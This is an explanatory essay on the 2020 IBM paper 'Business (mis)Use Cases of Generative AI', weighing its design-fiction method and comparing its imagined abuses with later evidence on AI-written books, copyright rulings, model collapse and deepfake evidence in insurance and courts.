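# "Business (mis)Use Cases of Generative AI" (2020): the abuses IBM researchers imagined and what has happened since

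## How the study was done and what it can show

Generative AI is software that learns from examples to produce new text, images, audio or video. In *Business (mis)Use Cases of Generative AI* (2020), Houde, Liao and six colleagues, all at IBM Research, asked how companies and criminals might profit from abusing it. They adapted the business case, which sets out how a firm could make money from a technology, into "misuse" cases that set out how a bad actor could do so. They wrote each case as a short story and discussed the stories with six software engineers.

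The researchers wrote up the results as a six-page paper for a workshop on people and generative models making things together. Most of the speakers had more positive subjects, such as novelists who write with language models and composing tools for novice musicians. According to the programme, HAI-GEN's *IUI 2020 Workshop on Human-AI Co-Creation with Generative Models* (2020), the IBM paper had 20 minutes and was the only paper in a session called "The Dark Side of Generative Approaches". The workshop was part of a conference in Cagliari, Sardinia, but took place online on 17 March 2020. Papers were due by 20 December 2019, so the engineers very probably gave their views that year. The proceedings came out only in 2021, according to *HAI-GEN+user2agent@IUI 2020* in dblp, a computer science bibliography.

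### What generative AI could do at the time

The best-known text generator was GPT-2. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it did not release the full version until November 2019, nine months after announcing it. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) described a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that could write coherent paragraphs. Researchers at Cornell University selected its most readable news stories and showed them to people, who found them about as credible as real New York Times articles. The selection mattered because quality varied even among the chosen samples. OpenAI's own detector could tell GPT-2's text from human text with about 95% accuracy. The company also watched public forums and found talk of misuse but no direct evidence of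 it.

StyleGAN was available for generating images of faces. According to *A Survey on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020), StyleGAN's successor, StyleGAN2, removed the droplet-like blobs that had marred the earlier images.

Video was cruder. A deepfake is a realistic AI-made image, video or recording of something that did not happen. Fortune (2019) reported that Deeptrace, a security firm in Amsterdam, had counted 14,678 deepfake videos, almost double the number seven months earlier. Pornography made up 96% of them, and DW's *'Deepfake' technology sees dramatic rise* (2019) described it as mostly famous women's faces on nude footage. The workshop's organisers thought recent deepfakes of Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates were almost indistinguishable from human-made content. Specialists in IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web* were less impressed,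 saying that amateurs struggled with the free software and that ordinary face swaps did not convince. Both judgments could be right, since the organisers were describing showpieces and the specialists were describing what amateurs could make with downloaded software.

Houde and colleagues described the area as "in its infancy for business use". They would have found very few cases of companies abusing generative AI, which is a large part of why they used stories instead.

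### Stories as a way of asking questions

A design fiction is a short story about an imagined product or event, written to make people think about what a technology could lead to. The science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling defined it in an interview with Slate (2012) as "the deliberate use of diegetic prototypes to suspend disbelief about change". A diegetic prototype is an object in the world of a story that the characters use as if it were ordinary. Sterling's example was the tablet computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which came up decades later in the lawsuits between Samsung and Apple.

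Researchers use such stories in two ways. Some present the fiction as the finished work, as designers did with an invented IKEA catalogue. Others use it as a probe, showing people the story and treating their responses as the data. *Homes for life* (Schulte, Marshall and Cox, 2016) introduced the term "design fiction probe" with a story about a smart house for someone with a chronic condition such as dementia, following the house from purchase to the end of its use. The IBM stories are also probes, so the quality of the study does not depend on whether they come true.

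The method grew out of earlier work by two of the IBM authors. Liao and Muller (2019), in *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions*, wanted to learn which values people would want an AI system to respect, and proposed to find out by giving them unfinished stories to complete. (The names on the 2020 paper run in alphabetical order, so Michael Muller's fourth place gives no hint of the size of Muller's share in it.)

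Their main example was "The Nanny Bot". Two parents who are going back to work order a part-time robot nanny from a website. They copy their friends' specifications, and the story stops as they begin to look at the options for personality, skin colour and gender. Six volunteers took part in interviews and writing tasks. A group at a 2017 research meeting drew up the shop's list of options rather than designing a single robot, because its members might never have agreed on one. The interviews drew out people's reasons well, while the writers went further into what happened afterwards. Some of the values that emerged, such as trust and punctuality, were ones any designer might expect. Others, such as passing on a family's language and habits, were specific to childcare. Participants differed widely over how much autonomy the robot should have and how much privacy they required.

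Another story was about how the owner of an apple orchard should choose between robot pickers and migrant workers. Participants rejected the choice and suggested employing people for the most expensive varieties and robots for the rest. A questionnaire that offered only the two options could not have recorded that answer. Liao and Muller found all this encouraging, but warned that reactions varied so much between people that it would be hard to develop principled rules for writing the stories.

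### The sessions

For the 2020 study, the authors wrote three stories of about half a page, one each for text, video and audio. In the text story, a website rewrites other people's books so thoroughly that its customers can sell them as their own. In the video story, a health insurer refuses to pay for a woman's treatment because a faked video shows her smoking. In the audio story, the outcome of a murder trial depends on a recording that may be fake.

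Each session began with a short explanation of generative techniques and how people might use them maliciously. The engineer then read part one of a story, set in 2020, and invented the worst misuse that could follow by 2030. After that, the researchers revealed part two, their own version of 2030, and asked seven questions. The first two were about how plausible and how serious the misuse was. The next two were about how to change the story for the worse and for the better. The last three were about how people might prevent such a future, whether they could find a way out of it, and who should take charge of improving matters.

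Each engineer then repeated these steps for the other two stories. The researchers varied the order of the stories between engineers so that tiredness or novelty would not always affect the same one. Each story took about 15 minutes, which left less than two minutes for each question after the engineer had read two texts and invented a future.

The engineers, two women and four men, were all practised in AI techniques and came from the same research organisation as the authors. Two of the researchers independently looked for themes in the transcripts and recordings, then combined their findings. They saw no clear differences between the three stories, so they reported the themes for all three together. The authors noted that the comments "stayed at a quite general level", and general comments tend to sound alike whatever the story, so the lack of clear differences doesn't show that faked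 text, video and audio raise the same problems.

Asking each engineer to imagine a future before showing them the researchers' version revealed a contrast in how they viewed the quality of machine-written text. While inventing their own stories, the engineers suggested that it might be better than human writing for some purposes. After reading the researchers' stories, they worried about a slide into mediocrity. Houde and colleagues took such contrasts as a sign that the method can teach both engineers and researchers something. The contrasts are also a reason for caution, because the engineers' comments on quality seem to have depended on whose story they were discussing.

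### What the engineers thought

The researchers disagreed about how plausible such futures were. Some felt they were inevitable, because fakes were getting easier to make and people are often malevolent. Others thought them unlikely because they expected laws, regulators, market forces and new technical checks to hinder the abuses. They also argued that societies have generally been good at authenticating the things they care about, such as money and passports.

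Both camps could agree that fakes would become easy to make, but they disagreed about whether institutions would respond well enough. The comparison with money and passports is weaker than it looks. A state issues these, builds security features into them and trains people to check them, whereas a wedding video has no official issuer, and the person filming it has no particular reason to make it easy to verify.

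Engineers' judgments of seriousness largely followed their judgments of plausibility, so they regarded futures they found implausible as not serious. The researchers had good reason to ask about the two separately, because an unlikely event can still be terrible. The exception was a remark that a single blemish in a person's health record could profoundly affect their chances of getting insurance. This seems right, and doubting that whole industries will run on fakes by 2030 is no reason to doubt that a single fake could ruin someone.

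When the researchers asked how a scenario could be better, the engineers suggested good uses for generative AI. These ideas were reasonable, but none of them would help the woman whose insurer has refused to pay. The technology could produce portraits of lost loved ones at the age they would have reached by now, and give a high-quality voice to people with severe communication disabilities. It could also adjust speakers' accents in emergency calls so that they understand each other faster, and produce cheap content for markets that publishers and broadcasters neglect.

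### What six engineers can show

Houde and colleagues reported that "some" engineers held one view and "others" another, but didn't say how many held each. Readers could have learned little from counts with only six engineers. If three of the six had called a story inevitable, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share of all such engineers who agreed would run from about 12% to 88%, even for a random sample.

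A small sample can also miss a view altogether. Imagine that the researchers had drawn their six engineers at random from a large population, and that everyone who held a view mentioned it. If a proportion *p* of the population holds the view, the probability that none of the six does is

(1 − *p*)⁶.

If 30% of engineers hold a view, the chance that the researchers would miss it is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. If 10% hold it, the chance is 0.9⁶, or about 53%.

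Even a few interviews are fairly likely to pick up widespread views. Guest, Namey and Chen (2020), in *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, cite the same kind of calculation, in which a view that 55% of people share will turn up in six interviews more than 99% of the time. They also cite a study of 60 in-depth interviews in which the first six yielded 70% of all the themes. The number of interviews needed rises quickly for rarer views. Weller, Vickers and colleagues (2018), in *Open-ended interview questions and saturation*, calculate that a researcher needs 14 interviews for a 95% chance of hearing something that one person in five would say.

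The study was further from this ideal than the arithmetic suggests. The engineers were colleagues who probably shared some assumptions, so an opinion common elsewhere could be rare among them. Guest and colleagues add that not mentioning a theme is different from rejecting it. Weller and colleagues also found, across the 28 sets of lists they analysed, that ten people produced 95% of the most prominent ideas when each listed everything they could think of, but only 53% when each gave three answers. An engineer with 15 minutes for a story was probably closer to giving three answers.

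The stories concern authors, patients, insurers and courts, but the participants included no novelist whose book someone had copied, no victim of a fake, no insurance investigator and no lawyer. Their absence shows in the results, where the IBM researchers found the engineers more nuanced about technical countermeasures than about regulation and legislation. Liao and Muller had wanted participatory stories to shift the inquiry from technology experts to users, but the 2020 study relied on engineers. The IBM researchers recognised this weakness and ended the paper by calling for "more diverse informants".

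The researchers still had a decent reason to work this way. The method took about four and a half hours of conversation in all, and they could use it at once, "rather than waiting to 'see what happens'". The argument for starting early rests on the Collingridge dilemma. As Mauri, Bozzon and Colombo (2026) explain in *A Taxonomy of Design Futures Processes for Ethical Reflection on Technologies*, a technology is easiest to change while it is new, when its consequences are hardest to foresee, and by the time they are clear, it is hard to change. In 2019 nobody had the data to estimate how often insurers would rely on faked videos. Researchers could, however, collect a range of possible abuses, with reasons for and against expecting them, and six informed people are enough to make a start on that.

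Scenarios "do not predict the future", according to *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 59 full papers from the decade to January 2025. They help people think about what they may have to face, and they make abstract dangers concrete enough for laypeople to judge. The review excluded workshop papers, so it did not cover the IBM paper. Ten of the 59 papers aimed mainly to anticipate threats, as the IBM paper did, while 22 used scenarios to learn what the people affected by a technology need and value. The review also cited evidence that experts left to themselves tend to be biased when they try to foresee risks. Non-experts wrote or evaluated the scenarios in 64% of the papers.

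Researchers still know little about how the set-up of such an exercise shapes what people say in it. Mauri and colleagues, who reviewed 32 case studies, began by noting that this was unclear. It may have affected the IBM study, whose engineers read the authors' gloomy ending before answering all seven questions. A survey could test how much that matters. The questionnaire in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) comes close. It randomly assigns people either to a scenario that describes only a use of generative AI or to one that includes a failure. Those who see only the use describe something that could go wrong and rate its likelihood on a five-point scale. With enough respondents, researchers can use such answers to estimate how common different opinions are. They would still be measuring what people expect to happen, and would need other evidence to establish what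 an insurer actually does.

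## Rewriting other people's books

The IBM researchers' text story opens with a pop-up advertisement for MakeMyStory.com, an imaginary website for people who have tried to write the Great American Novel and never got past the first chapter. Its software analyses someone else's book in depth and produces a version that is as compelling as the original but different enough for the customer to pass it off as their own. It can write the new version in any language, so the customer can sell it in more countries.

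By 2030, previously unknown writers have flooded Amazon with books, and MakeMyStory has added a Remix function that blends several works into one. A few prominent authors have gone to court to shut the site down, and others have sued its customers and failed. Houde and colleagues gave three reasons for the failures. The company has declared its software proprietary, and the courts have so far accepted that nobody may examine it. The rewritten books pass every known test for originality. Remix also makes it almost impossible to trace a book to its sources.

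The software's secrecy is the least convincing obstacle. US courts routinely let the other side's experts inspect trade secrets under a confidentiality order. The IBM researchers also seem to have had doubts, since they added "go figure". The advertisement would help the plaintiffs too, because it says that the software works from other people's books.

Passing an originality test would not settle a copyright case either. Plagiarism software mostly looks for matching words, but a court asks whether the new book took a substantial part of the earlier book's expression. That can include a detailed plot, even if every sentence is new. If a MakeMyStory novel followed one thriller scene by scene, the thriller's author could well win a lawsuit, but would first have to notice the copying. Remix is a harder problem, because a book that takes a little from each of twenty novels may not take enough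 from any one of them to infringe its copyright.

### What the engineers thought about machine-written books

The engineers were fairly relaxed about ownership. One view was that all work derives in some sense from earlier work, so automatically derived work might be acceptable too. The premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A novelist who has read a hundred thrillers takes conventions from them, whereas a MakeMyStory customer takes one writer's finished book and sells a disguised version of it. The argument works better for Remix. If it blends enough books, it is hard to say how its borrowing differs from a well-read novelist's, except that it is faster.

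One engineer wondered whether people would have to acknowledge AI as a co-creator. The engineers also expected a niche market for hand-crafted writing, with "written by humans" sections at the back of bookshops. They expected a growing trade in digital forensics for ownership disputes, too. Generative AI might also produce a book for a single reader, which would disrupt a business that sells the same text to many people.

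The engineers at first hoped that machines might sometimes write better than people, but after reading the researchers' version of 2030, they feared a slide into mediocrity instead. They foresaw fakes built on other fakes in a "never ending resounding echo chamber of cyber-generated nonsense", and several feared a loss of art. They thought the slide might not last, since much of the output could be "boring as hell". Books sold since then give each view some support.

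### The flood

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, found that monthly book releases on Amazon tripled between 2022 and late 2025. They have revised this working paper more than once. For the May 2026 version, *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, they used Amazon's search pages to count new English-language e-books in 30 categories. The total was about 100,000 a month until mid-2022 and peaked at over 300,000 in late 2025.

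To find out what these books were like, they drew 160 random titles for each category and month, about 331,000 in all, and weighted them to represent the ten million e-books released from 2020 to 2025. They used the number of ratings a book received to approximate its sales. For 48,193 of the titles, they ran a 1,000-word preview through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, and counted a book as containing AI text unless Pangram classified the passage as fully human. The share of books counted this way was close to zero until the end of 2022, then rose to 30% during 2023, 45% during 2024 and more than 60% during 2025.

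Detectors make mistakes, and a preview covers only part of a book, but the counts can be used to check Pangram's result. If AI accounts for all the growth since 2022, about 200,000 of the 300,000 books released in a month in late 2025 should contain AI-generated text. That share, two-thirds, is close to what Pangram found.

Amazon disputes the size of the increase. According to a New York Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *generated book slop* (2026), the company said its own records indicated a smaller one but refused to release them. Amazon has the best data, but outsiders can't check its claim without seeing them. Copyright registrations barely changed between 2020 and 2024, but they don't settle the matter because self-published authors often don't register their books.

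Most of the new books had few readers. Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that a book containing AI text would collect about 61% fewer ratings over six years than a human-written one from the same category and month. Much of this gap arose because newcomers and authors with less successful earlier books were the most likely to use AI. When the economists compared books by the same author, only 35% to 40% of the gap remained. The gap also narrowed between 2023 and 2025, apparently because the technology improved.

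Readers gained little relative to the large increase in choice. Using a standard model of how shoppers choose between products, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that books containing AI text raised the value readers got from 2025's new releases by about 7%, compared with the human-written releases alone. The extra titles improved the middle of the market, but the top 200 in each category and month were no better than before. In January 2026, Reimers and Waldfogel had estimated an eventual gain of 25% to 50%, using a method that did not separate AI books from human ones. In the abstract of their latest revision, they call the gain modest and give no percentage.

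None of this shows that the new books are disguised copies. A detector can suggest that a machine wrote a travel guide, but it can't identify which guide, if any, the machine was imitating. The growth was greatest in travel, where the busiest month of 2025 had nine times as many releases as the busiest month of 2022. In literature and fiction, which would presumably include the Great American Novel, the increase was only about 30%.

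Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, came closer to addressing copying. They ran the full text of 14,419 genre-fiction e-books, nearly all self-published, through the AI detector Pangram and matched the results with Amazon sales records. Books with more than a quarter of their text flagged as AI made up 20% of the sample but 12% of sales in the period around their release. Some still did very well, and the most successful earned $643,000 in its first year, before Amazon's cut.

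The team then searched the bestsellers for rare expressions, defined as runs of five or more words that appear in at most five Google Books volumes and nowhere in a large snapshot of the internet. One example was "The question circled his mind like a vulture". Such expressions made up 45.0% of the text in the 50 top-selling AI-heavy books, 37.7% in the 50 top-selling books with no detected AI text, and 19.1% in 200 books that had won or been nominated for literary awards.

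Remix's output might look like this, echoing many books with no traceable source. But the human-written bestsellers had most of the same overlap, so a high score is poor evidence of copying. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot show that a book copied any specific title.

### Imitations and labels

The nearest real counterpart to a MakeMyStory customer is "Blake Whiting", who published 13 books on history and archaeology in one week in autumn 2025. The journalist Andrew Lawler argued in The American Scholar article *Who Is Blake Whiting?* that unknown people were using this name and AI tools to repackage the work of real researchers and reporters, including his own magazine features. One of the books, *1177 BC Revisited*, covers the same subject as a popular history by the archaeologist Eric Cline. Cline called the Whiting book "a complete rip off" that reshaped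 the material without cutting and pasting, but admitted that it "reads beautifully and is accurate".

Whiting's books contain no direct quotations, which would have made the borrowing easier to spot. Readers on Amazon praised one of them for its clear organisation. Lawler's evidence is the resemblance, the impossible pace and the lack of any trace of a real Whiting. This is strong evidence that the author is fake, but weaker evidence that any particular source was used, because Lawler has no record of what went into the software. Authors in the IBM story would also have little evidence beyond resemblance.

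Other sellers make little effort to disguise their copying or impersonation. In 2023 the publishing expert Jane Friedman found books on sale under her name that she had not written. Amazon first asked whether she had trademarked her name, and removed the books after the case attracted attention, according to Axios' *AI-generated books are infiltrating online bookstores* (2023). When Kara Swisher published a memoir, 404 Media's *ai generated kara swisher biographies flood amazon* described a biography of her just below it in Amazon's search results, with a different woman on the cover. In September 2026 the author Sarah Kendzior complained of a supposed biography that was a near-verbatim copy of her own book under an invented byline. She had also received an email from an AI "publicist" offering to promote it (Kendzior 2026). A copy that close would fail the simplest originality test. These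 sellers rely on confused shoppers and lax checks, so they don't need MakeMyStory's sophistication.

According to KPBS (2024), Friedman thought in early 2024 that such books were easy to recognise because they were generic. Cline's verdict on a book published in November 2025 suggests that readers can no longer rely on this. Professional publishers can also miss machine-written text. Hachette cancelled the horror novel *Shy Girl* in 2026 after an outside analysis found it to be largely AI-generated.

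Labels do little to help shoppers identify AI-written books. Amazon requires self-publishers to tell it when AI created their text, even if they edited the result heavily, but not when AI only assisted them, and it does not show their answers to buyers. Entangled Text's *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026), published by the maker of an AI writing tool, compared archived copies of the rule with the current page and found the wording unchanged since September 2023. In 2026, Amazon did set a new weekly limit of two titles per format for each publisher. None of the books that Chakrabarty and colleagues examined included a disclosure of whether they contained AI text.

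The engineers' "written by humans" label now exists, but on individual books rather than a section of the shop. The Authors Guild, a US writers' organisation, introduced a "Human Authored" mark in January 2025. Authors declare for themselves that their books qualify, and because the mark is voluntary, shoppers can't infer anything from its absence. The Guild also wants compulsory labels for AI-generated books, which would be more informative if sellers complied.

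### Two copyright questions

Authors can object to a company copying their books to train a model, or to someone selling text that imitates a particular book. The plaintiffs in the IBM story mainly object to imitation, while the biggest real cases have been about training.

US law on training is unsettled. In June 2025, in Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use, the exception that permits some copying without the owner's consent. He also ruled that fair use did not cover keeping a permanent library of pirated books. That September, Anthropic agreed to settle the authors' class action for $1.5 billion, according to the investors' site Stocktwits. The settlement set no precedent and left the ruling on training in place.

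Also in June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in Kadrey v. Meta because the authors had too little evidence that its AI training harmed the market for their books. But he thought other authors might win by showing market dilution, in which a mass of AI-written books crowds out human ones. The US Copyright Office has endorsed this theory.

Chakrabarty and colleagues offer some of the missing evidence. They found that, among books with no detected AI text, revenue per book from pre-orders and the first 90 days after release fell in seven of eight genres between 2023 and 2025. It rose by 35% in fantasy, supernatural and horror, the genre where AI text appeared latest and was least common. This pattern fits dilution, but genres differ in many other ways, so it does not prove that AI caused the losses.

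Reimers and Waldfogel found that writers who were active before large language models have been releasing more books. This is compatible with writers earning less from each book, because they may publish more to make up for it.

Whether an imitation infringes copyright depends on how similar it is to the original, whoever or whatever wrote it. In *AI stole my book and sold it online*, lyz recounts that a judge dismissed the argument that everything ChatGPT writes infringes because it was trained on copyrighted books. In October 2025, Judge Sidney Stein allowed George R. R. Martin and other authors to pursue a narrower claim against OpenAI over detailed summaries of their books, since a jury could find these substantially similar to the originals. Stein did not decide whether fair use would excuse the summaries.

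A rewrite of a single novel is therefore fairly exposed to a lawsuit. Lawler and Cline would have a weaker case, because copyright does not protect historical facts or archaeological findings, however much work went into them. Unlike the writers in the IBM story, they also don't know whom to sue, since Amazon keeps the identity behind "Blake Whiting" confidential. A court can order a company to reveal a name, but a freelance writer would have to pay for the case first.

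A MakeMyStory customer who only chose a book and pressed a button would own little or no copyright in the result, and could not stop a rival from copying it. The Copyright Office protects AI output only where a human author has determined enough of its expressive elements, and writing prompts is not enough. In March 2025, a federal appeals court confirmed in Thaler v. Perlmutter that the author of a copyrighted work must be human. The customer could still sell the book, which may be all that matters to someone who publishes a dozen a week. The engineer's question about co-creators has a clear answer in US law, which does not recognise AI as an author.

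### Text that feeds on itself

The engineers' "echo chamber" has a technical counterpart called model collapse. A model that learns from the output of earlier models can gradually lose the variety of the original data. To see how, we can draw 100 numbers from a bell curve and fit a new bell curve to them, using their average and their variance (the average squared distance from that average). We then draw 100 new numbers from the fitted curve, discard the old ones and repeat.

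Any 100 numbers lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true centre of the curve they came from. The fitted variance is therefore a little too small, by 1% in expectation, and each round repeats the error on top of the last. After *t* rounds the expected variance, as a share of the original, is

0.99ᵗ.

This falls from 99% after one round to about 37% after 100. Extreme values become rare first, which in fiction would mean fewer odd plots and unexpected sentences.

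The collapse depends on throwing the old numbers away. If each round instead adds 100 new numbers to all the earlier ones and fits the curve to the whole collection, the expected loss in round *k* is only 1%/*k*², because each new batch is a smaller part of the collection. The loss is 1% in the first round, 0.25% in the second and 0.11% in the third, and it never adds up to more than about 1.6%.

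Real models behave similarly. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues trained successive language models on short children's stories. The models got worse when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but not when the researchers added it to that data. They found the same pattern in models that generate images and molecules.

AI developers can do likewise, since they still have the books that people wrote before 2023. But they also need new human writing, because a model can't learn how people write now from old books. Reimers and Waldfogel found that the number of new books without detected AI text has held roughly steady, so there is still plenty to collect. However, those books now make up less than half of new releases and seldom carry a label, so developers would have to use detectors to find them.

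## Faked recordings as evidence in insurance and in court

In one of the IBM researchers' stories, an author loses money because someone has copied and disguised their book. In the other two, people could lose their medical care or their liberty because of a faked recording. The recording reaches someone who has to make a decision, the person it harms cannot disprove it, and the decision stands.

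The video story is about Jane, who has never smoked and says so on the health form for her new job. Later that year she develops early-stage emphysema, a lung disease, and begins expensive treatment. Her insurer refuses to pay because its representative has found an online video of her smoking at her best friend's wedding the month before, in the blue dress she really wore. Jane knows the video is fake but doesn't know how to prove it. By 2030 in the story, health insurers are rejecting claims over videos of customers base jumping or visiting war zones. Car insurers have "evidence" of earlier damage, and life insurers have "evidence" that dead customers are alive. Legislators have banned these practices, but the bans have little effect because nobody can tell whether a video is fake or prove that one is genuine.

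The wedding video would be weak evidence even if it were real. Jane seems to have filled in the form well before the wedding, so smoking a cigarette there would not show that she had lied, and it could not have given her emphysema. Since 2014, US law has also barred most health plans from refusing to cover pre-existing illnesses, although they may charge smokers more. The story would be more plausible with a life insurer, which can often cancel a recent policy if the customer lied about smoking. Houde and colleagues leave open who made the video. The insurer may not have faked anything, since it could simply use a convenient clip without asking where it came from.

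In the audio story, Walter Milgrim, a New York investor, is on trial for arranging his wife's murder. The prosecution plays a recording that a passenger supposedly made on a station platform that night, in which voices like those of Milgrim and the killer discuss payment. A defence expert then makes a new recording at the station and picks up a low hum from the wind in the overhead wires. The night of the murder was windy too, but the prosecution's recording has no hum. The story breaks off before the verdict. By 2030, a newly discovered tool can synthesise background sound in great detail, including how the weather interacts with a particular place. A whistleblower alleges that several prominent New York cases relied on its output. Nobody can tell which recordings were real, so genuine evidence comes under suspicion too.

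### What one recording is worth

The engineers expected any single piece of content to carry less weight as fakes spread, and thought that people would need several independent sources instead. Simple arithmetic bears them out. Suppose that a recording like the one from the station has a 10% chance of turning up if Milgrim is guilty, and a 0.1% chance if he is innocent and someone has to fake it. The recording is then

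0.10 / 0.001 = 100

times as likely to turn up if he is guilty. If cheap software makes a fake ten times likelier, the ratio drops to 10. A second recording, from a passenger with no connection to the first, would bring it back to 10 × 10 = 100.

The multiplication works only if the recordings are independent, and the engineers warned that someone might fake several sources that agree with one another. If a forger can make two recordings almost as easily as one, the second adds almost no evidence, however well it matches the first.

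They also thought people might make verified videos of themselves for protection, as drivers already do with dashboard cameras. A dashboard camera is useful because accidents usually happen in front of it, but Jane would have to film her whole life to prove that she has never smoked. Other guests' footage might be enough to discredit this video, though. The engineers also expected surveillance to become more important if people could verify where the footage came from, and thought privacy laws might need revising.

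More surveillance would mainly help whoever owns the cameras. The papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the rules of evidence in US federal courts, include one example, DeMissie v. Ford (2026). A plaintiff suing a casino after a scuffle with its security staff claimed that police and casino footage contained deepfake speech, and pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in the casino's video. The police answered with a statement from their systems administrator, and the casino's owner with a report from a forensic analyst. The plaintiff had no expert to contradict them, and the judge, who also watched the footage, found no sign of alteration. The judge may well have been right, but a plaintiff with a justified complaint would have been at the same disadvantage.

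The engineers' gloomier predictions were that governments might ban generative AI for everyone but themselves, with dire results, and that people might stop caring about truth. Such a ban would be especially worrying in criminal trials, where the state usually presents the recording.

### Fakes that customers send to insurers

Most of the recorded abuse in insurance involves customers deceiving insurers rather than the reverse. In a February 2026 Forbes article included in the papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, Lars Daniel reported that claimants had submitted AI-generated photos of damage that passed an initial review, and security footage with altered timestamps. In at least one case, someone had fabricated an entire video of an online medical appointment to support a disability claim.

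Daniel also cited two industry figures. McLarens, a British firm that assesses claims for insurers, reported a 300% rise in suspected fake documents in early 2023, and the insurer Allianz warned of a threefold jump in manipulated images, videos and documents over one reporting period. Forged invoices and photos edited by hand count too, so neither figure measures AI fraud alone. McLarens also counted suspected fakes rather than proven ones. Daniel did not give the starting numbers, without which the increases mean little, and firms that look harder for fakes will find more of them.

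There seems to be no documented case of an insurer using a faked video to reject a claim. In April 2026, Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts rules for the committee, collected seven recent court cases about alleged deepfakes, none of which involved an insurer. This is roughly what one would expect, because a customer can gain an entire payout from one fake, whereas an insurer would have to fake many videos to make much money, and more staff would learn of it each time. But customers in Jane's position may give up or settle before a court hears about the video, so the lack of cases is only weak evidence that this never happens.

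Insurers also have an easier way to abuse the technology, without faking anything. The more fake photos customers send, the more plausibly an insurer can dismiss a genuine one as AI-generated and leave the customer to prove otherwise. An honest customer with a flooded kitchen would then be in much the same position as Jane.

### Fakes that reach the courts

In Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield (2025), a California court found that two of the plaintiffs' video exhibits were deepfakes. The figures in them spoke in a monotone, didn't pause where people normally would, and had mouth movements that didn't match their words. In another exhibit, someone had pasted a man in colour onto a black-and-white background. The judge dismissed the case as a punishment. The judge also suspected other exhibits, but did not have the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to check them. This supports the engineers'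 prediction of a growing need for digital forensics, though that work still has to be funded. Capra thought these were among the worst deepfakes ever made, so the case is little evidence that courts would catch better ones.

In Matter of M.S. (2026), New York's highest court considered videos that appeared to show an adult sexually abusing a child, in a room with the same furniture as the real one. The court held by four votes to three that nobody had authenticated the videos, meaning that nobody had shown they were what the party offering them said they were. It did not have to find that they were fake. The majority thought the matching furniture proved little, because most fabricated videos build on real places and people. The IBM researchers had likewise pointed out that once software can add the right hum to a recording, the hum no longer shows that someone made the recording at the station.

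The dissenting judges feared that anyone could now get a genuine video excluded by suggesting that it might be a deepfake. That did not happen in State v. Amyda (2026), an Iowa appeals case that also involved a video of sexual abuse. The defendant said the video might be a deepfake but offered no evidence, and the court found nothing wrong with admitting the video.

In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, surveyed federal trial and bankruptcy judges and the judges of two specialist courts to find out how often such disputes arise. It received 931 replies, a response rate of 45%. Only 15 judges had seen a photo, video or recording challenged as a deepfake in 2024 or 2025. Ten had seen one challenge, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four, for a total of 24 to 28.

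Even this small total may be too high. The researchers could trace only four of the cases, and two of those dated from 2022 and 2023, before the period in question. One of the two was a dispute over a zoomed-in clip rather than a fake. But the survey left out state judges, who hear most American criminal and family cases and decided Mendones, M.S. and Amyda.

One judge's reply led the researchers to United States v. Hernandez, the closest real counterpart to the murder story. An informant gave the government false audiovisual evidence, which led to the indictment of an innocent person. Prosecutors later had the case dismissed without explaining why. The details came out in open court only in January 2026, when a judge in Texas sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. The researchers did not describe how the informant made the evidence. In *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, Brinsa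 (2026) discussed what appears to be the same case and noted that nobody has established that generative AI was involved.

Anyone searching for rulings on fake evidence would have missed this case, because no judge ever ruled on whether the evidence was authentic. A count of challenges has a similar blind spot, since it leaves out every fake that nobody challenges. If people challenge a share *c* of the fakes they face, and *J* challenges turn out to be justified, the total number of fakes is roughly

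*J* / *c*.

Ten justified challenges would imply 20 fakes if people challenge half of them, but 200 if they challenge one in twenty. Nobody knows the share of fakes that people challenge (*c*), and it should fall as fakes become harder to notice, so the number of challenges could stay low while the number of fakes grew.

### A rule for deepfakes

Under the current federal rule, a party offering a recording needs only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find it authentic. The jury then decides how much to believe it. In Burnley v. Valentin (2026), a federal court in Virginia accepted a recorded phone call because a witness who knew the defendant's voice recognised it. Capra considered this standard too low for deepfakes, which can fool people who know a voice well.

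The committee has drafted an addition, Rule 901(c), with two steps. Anyone who claims that an item is a deepfake would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone fabricated it, at least in part, with generative AI. If they succeed, the party offering the item would have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic before the jury could see it. Challengers would normally have to give reasonable notice before the trial.

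Milgrim's lawyers could offer the expert's test recording from the station, along with weather records for the night of the murder. A judge would probably accept this as enough for an inquiry, although the missing hum shows only that something may be wrong with the sound. Ordinary editing or a phone's noise filter could have removed the hum.

The prosecution would then have to show that the recording was probably genuine. Under the committee's explanatory note, a witness's knowledge would not ordinarily be enough, because a deepfake might have fooled the witness. This is a good reason to doubt someone who merely recognises Milgrim's voice. It applies less to the passenger, who could be lying but could hardly be mistaken about standing on the platform and making a recording. The original file and the phone's location data would help too. If the judge still thought the recording was as likely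 to be fake as genuine, the jury would not hear it.

By 2030, the same defence would probably fail at the first step. A forger with the new tool would include the hum, so the expert would find no mismatch. The whistleblower's allegation is also not specific to Milgrim's recording. The draft rule would therefore help most against mediocre fakes. It also governs only what evidence a court admits, so people already convicted would have to seek a new trial by other means.

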